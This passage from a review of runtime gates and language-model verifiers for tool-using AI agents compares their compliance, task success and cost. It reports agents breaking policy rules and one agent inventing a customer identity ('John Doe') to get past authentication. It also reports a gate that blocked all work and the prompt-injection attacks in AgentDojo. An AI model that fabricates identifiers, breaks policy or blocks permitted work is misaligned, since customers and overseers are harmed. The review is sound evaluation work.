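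The choice of cases greatly affected the measured gain. On eight airline tasks selected because this kind of failure was common in them, the same runs showed a gain of 30.0 points instead of 12.4. A supplier who published only the 30.0-point gain would mislead readers, even though the measurement is real.

### A deterministic gate against a language-model verifier

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that builds them from a written policy. A language model extracts candidate rules, and ordinary code repairs or removes those that cannot work. The finished gate makes no calls to a language model and is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same facts.

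One candidate rule was a real example of the gate that blocks everything. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The extracted rule blocked every tool until that had happened, including the two tools that perform the authentication. An agent behind this gate would have complied with the rule without ever helping a customer. The repair step exempted those two tools.

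These checks look for rules that can't function, but they don't prove that the gate follows the policy. They also test each rule separately, so two rules that pass can still block each other's tools.

Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a verifier modelled on PolicyGuard, another research system, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change to the database. The airline results were:

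| | No gate | Deterministic gate | Language-model verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success in a single trial | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Success in all five trials | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Model calls for checking, in 250 runs | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per run | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

The deterministic gate was clearly cheaper and faster. It took about 3 microseconds per decision, whereas runs with the verifier lasted 74% longer on average. The study doesn't establish which had the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the difference in the rate of five successes in a row runs from 6 points in the gate's favour to 18 points in the verifier's, so the verifier could be considerably better. With a locally run model as the verifier, that rate fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's.

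Yu and colleagues measured compliance by checking the recorded runs against separate, hand-written rules. The share of the agent's changes to the airline database that broke at least one rule fell from 66.3% without a gate to 2.6% with it. But the number of changes also fell, from 353 to 116, and an agent that made no changes would have had no violations.

In the airline tasks, the share of safe completions, which are runs that succeed without a violation, rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, so the gate did more than stop the agent from acting. In retail, it rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if every change needs its own confirmation from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The policy's wording leaves some room for both readings.

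The hand-written rules also contained an error. The policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows cabin upgrades on them. These rules and the gate both treated the upgrades as forbidden, so they agreed on all of these false blocks. Yu and colleagues discovered the mistake only when they had another language model review the refusals and compared its objections with the policy and the records.

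The drop in ordinary task success also varied greatly with the type of work. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In its banking tasks, the gate reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In its tasks based on the messaging service Slack, successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

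The gate's rules mostly restrict the agent to recipients, channels and web pages that the user has named. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, but Slack users often ask for something that depends on what a message contains, such as a link a colleague posted. The gate can't distinguish this from an attack.

Yu, Kim and Choi work for the company that developed the system and have not released its code. They also wrote the AgentDojo policies and built their own version of the verifier. They did publish every rule the gate enforces, so outsiders can at least look for errors like the cabin-upgrade one.

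### Many blocks, few safe completions

Dantas and colleagues highlight a more discouraging result in their survey, from a study in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The original data don't show that blocking unsafe actions caused this low completion rate.

In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Sah, Sah and colleagues ran two small open models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 2,970 times in total. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. If it rejected three proposals in a row at one step, the third went ahead anyway. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of all runs that succeeded without a violation, and the verifier results are for the version that had the written policy.

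| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe, with verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or slightly higher. These figures don't support the wording Dantas and colleagues use for the finding, "Enforcement reduces SSR". A fairer summary is that agents almost never completed a task safely, with or without the verifier.

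The 94% figure is 94.1% before rounding and applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. In that setting, about 72 of the 345 runs with the policy verifier succeeded despite a violation. Three rejections in a row happened in only 28 runs in the whole study, so forced approvals can't explain most of those 72 successes. The verifier must have approved many violations itself, and the 94.1% may cover only the kinds it could detect.

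Most of the retail violations involved identifiers the model had invented. In one run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the invented details, and the benchmark recorded a success. A verifier that only reads text can easily miss an invented identifier. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result, but they have not tested this.

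Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, as runs without one. Rejections on their own seem to have done less harm. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool reported an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither a rejection nor an error.

Yu and colleagues report safe completion rates of 32% and 41% without a gate, far above any in this study. The two studies use different models, benchmark versions and definitions of a violation, so their results don't contradict each other. But the difference is a strong reason not to treat "under 5%" as a general property of gated agents.

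### How certain are the agent results?

Dantas and colleagues rate evidence with GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels of certainty. They rate the τ-bench finding Very Low, the lowest level, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They cite limitations in the study itself, a narrow type of task, and the lack of a second study with the same figures. The violation labels are another weakness, because Sah and colleagues checked their labelling program against GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models being tested.

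The survey also gives a Very Low rating to the claim that runtime enforcement can achieve 100% compliance in closed settings, a claim that rests on two studies. One tested Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. If others can reproduce this result, replacing forbidden calls may work better than refusing them for agents that recover badly from a block.

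Only two of the survey's nine main claims reach Moderate certainty. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, and the other is about the syntax of translated formulas. Neither is about whether gates work. Even these two ratings are generous, because the survey starts each claim at High, while GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low.

The survey's main search ended in May 2026, so its ratings don't include Reddy and colleagues' gates or NOMOS. Both would probably do little better under its criteria, since each comes from a single study in simulated settings. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on the same 50 tasks, and didn't check whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. Neither these two studies nor the τ-bench study used the strongest models available in late 2026, which might break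 fewer rules or recover better after a block.

### Measures to ask for together

Dantas and colleagues recommend reporting three measures side by side: the share of safety rules that the specification language can express, the safe success rate, and the delay. They advise against merging these into one number. A buyer would set a minimum share of expressible rules and a maximum delay, then choose the qualifying system with the highest safe success rate.

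That is a sensible rule, but it leaves out false blocks and doesn't distinguish a rule the language can express from one the gate actually enforces. A buyer should ask for a longer list:

| Measure | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Rules proved or enforced, with their assumptions and the policy clauses left out | More than half of the retail violations that passed Yu and colleagues' gate fell under two clauses it did not encode |
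| Violations per run as well as per action | The rate per action can hide a change in how often the agent acts |
| Safe completions with and without the gate | The buyer may blame the gate for failures that the agent already had |
| False blocks for each rule | A good average can hide a rule like Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate |
| Success on ordinary work of the buyer's own kind | A bank's results would badly mislead a company that wants a messaging assistant |
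| Delay and cost, including the slowest runs | With the language-model verifier, the slowest 5% of runs took at least 2.8 times as long as the gate's |
| What happens after a crash or repeated rejections | A gate may let an action through unchecked |

For the vessel, the list would include the proof of R1 to R3 with its 4 bar/s assumption, the numbers of false blocks and spurious trips per year, and production with and without the gate. All of these must come from the same version and settings of the gate. If a supplier proves R1 with a limit of 80 bar but measures production with a limit of 85 bar, the proof and the production figure apply to different gates.
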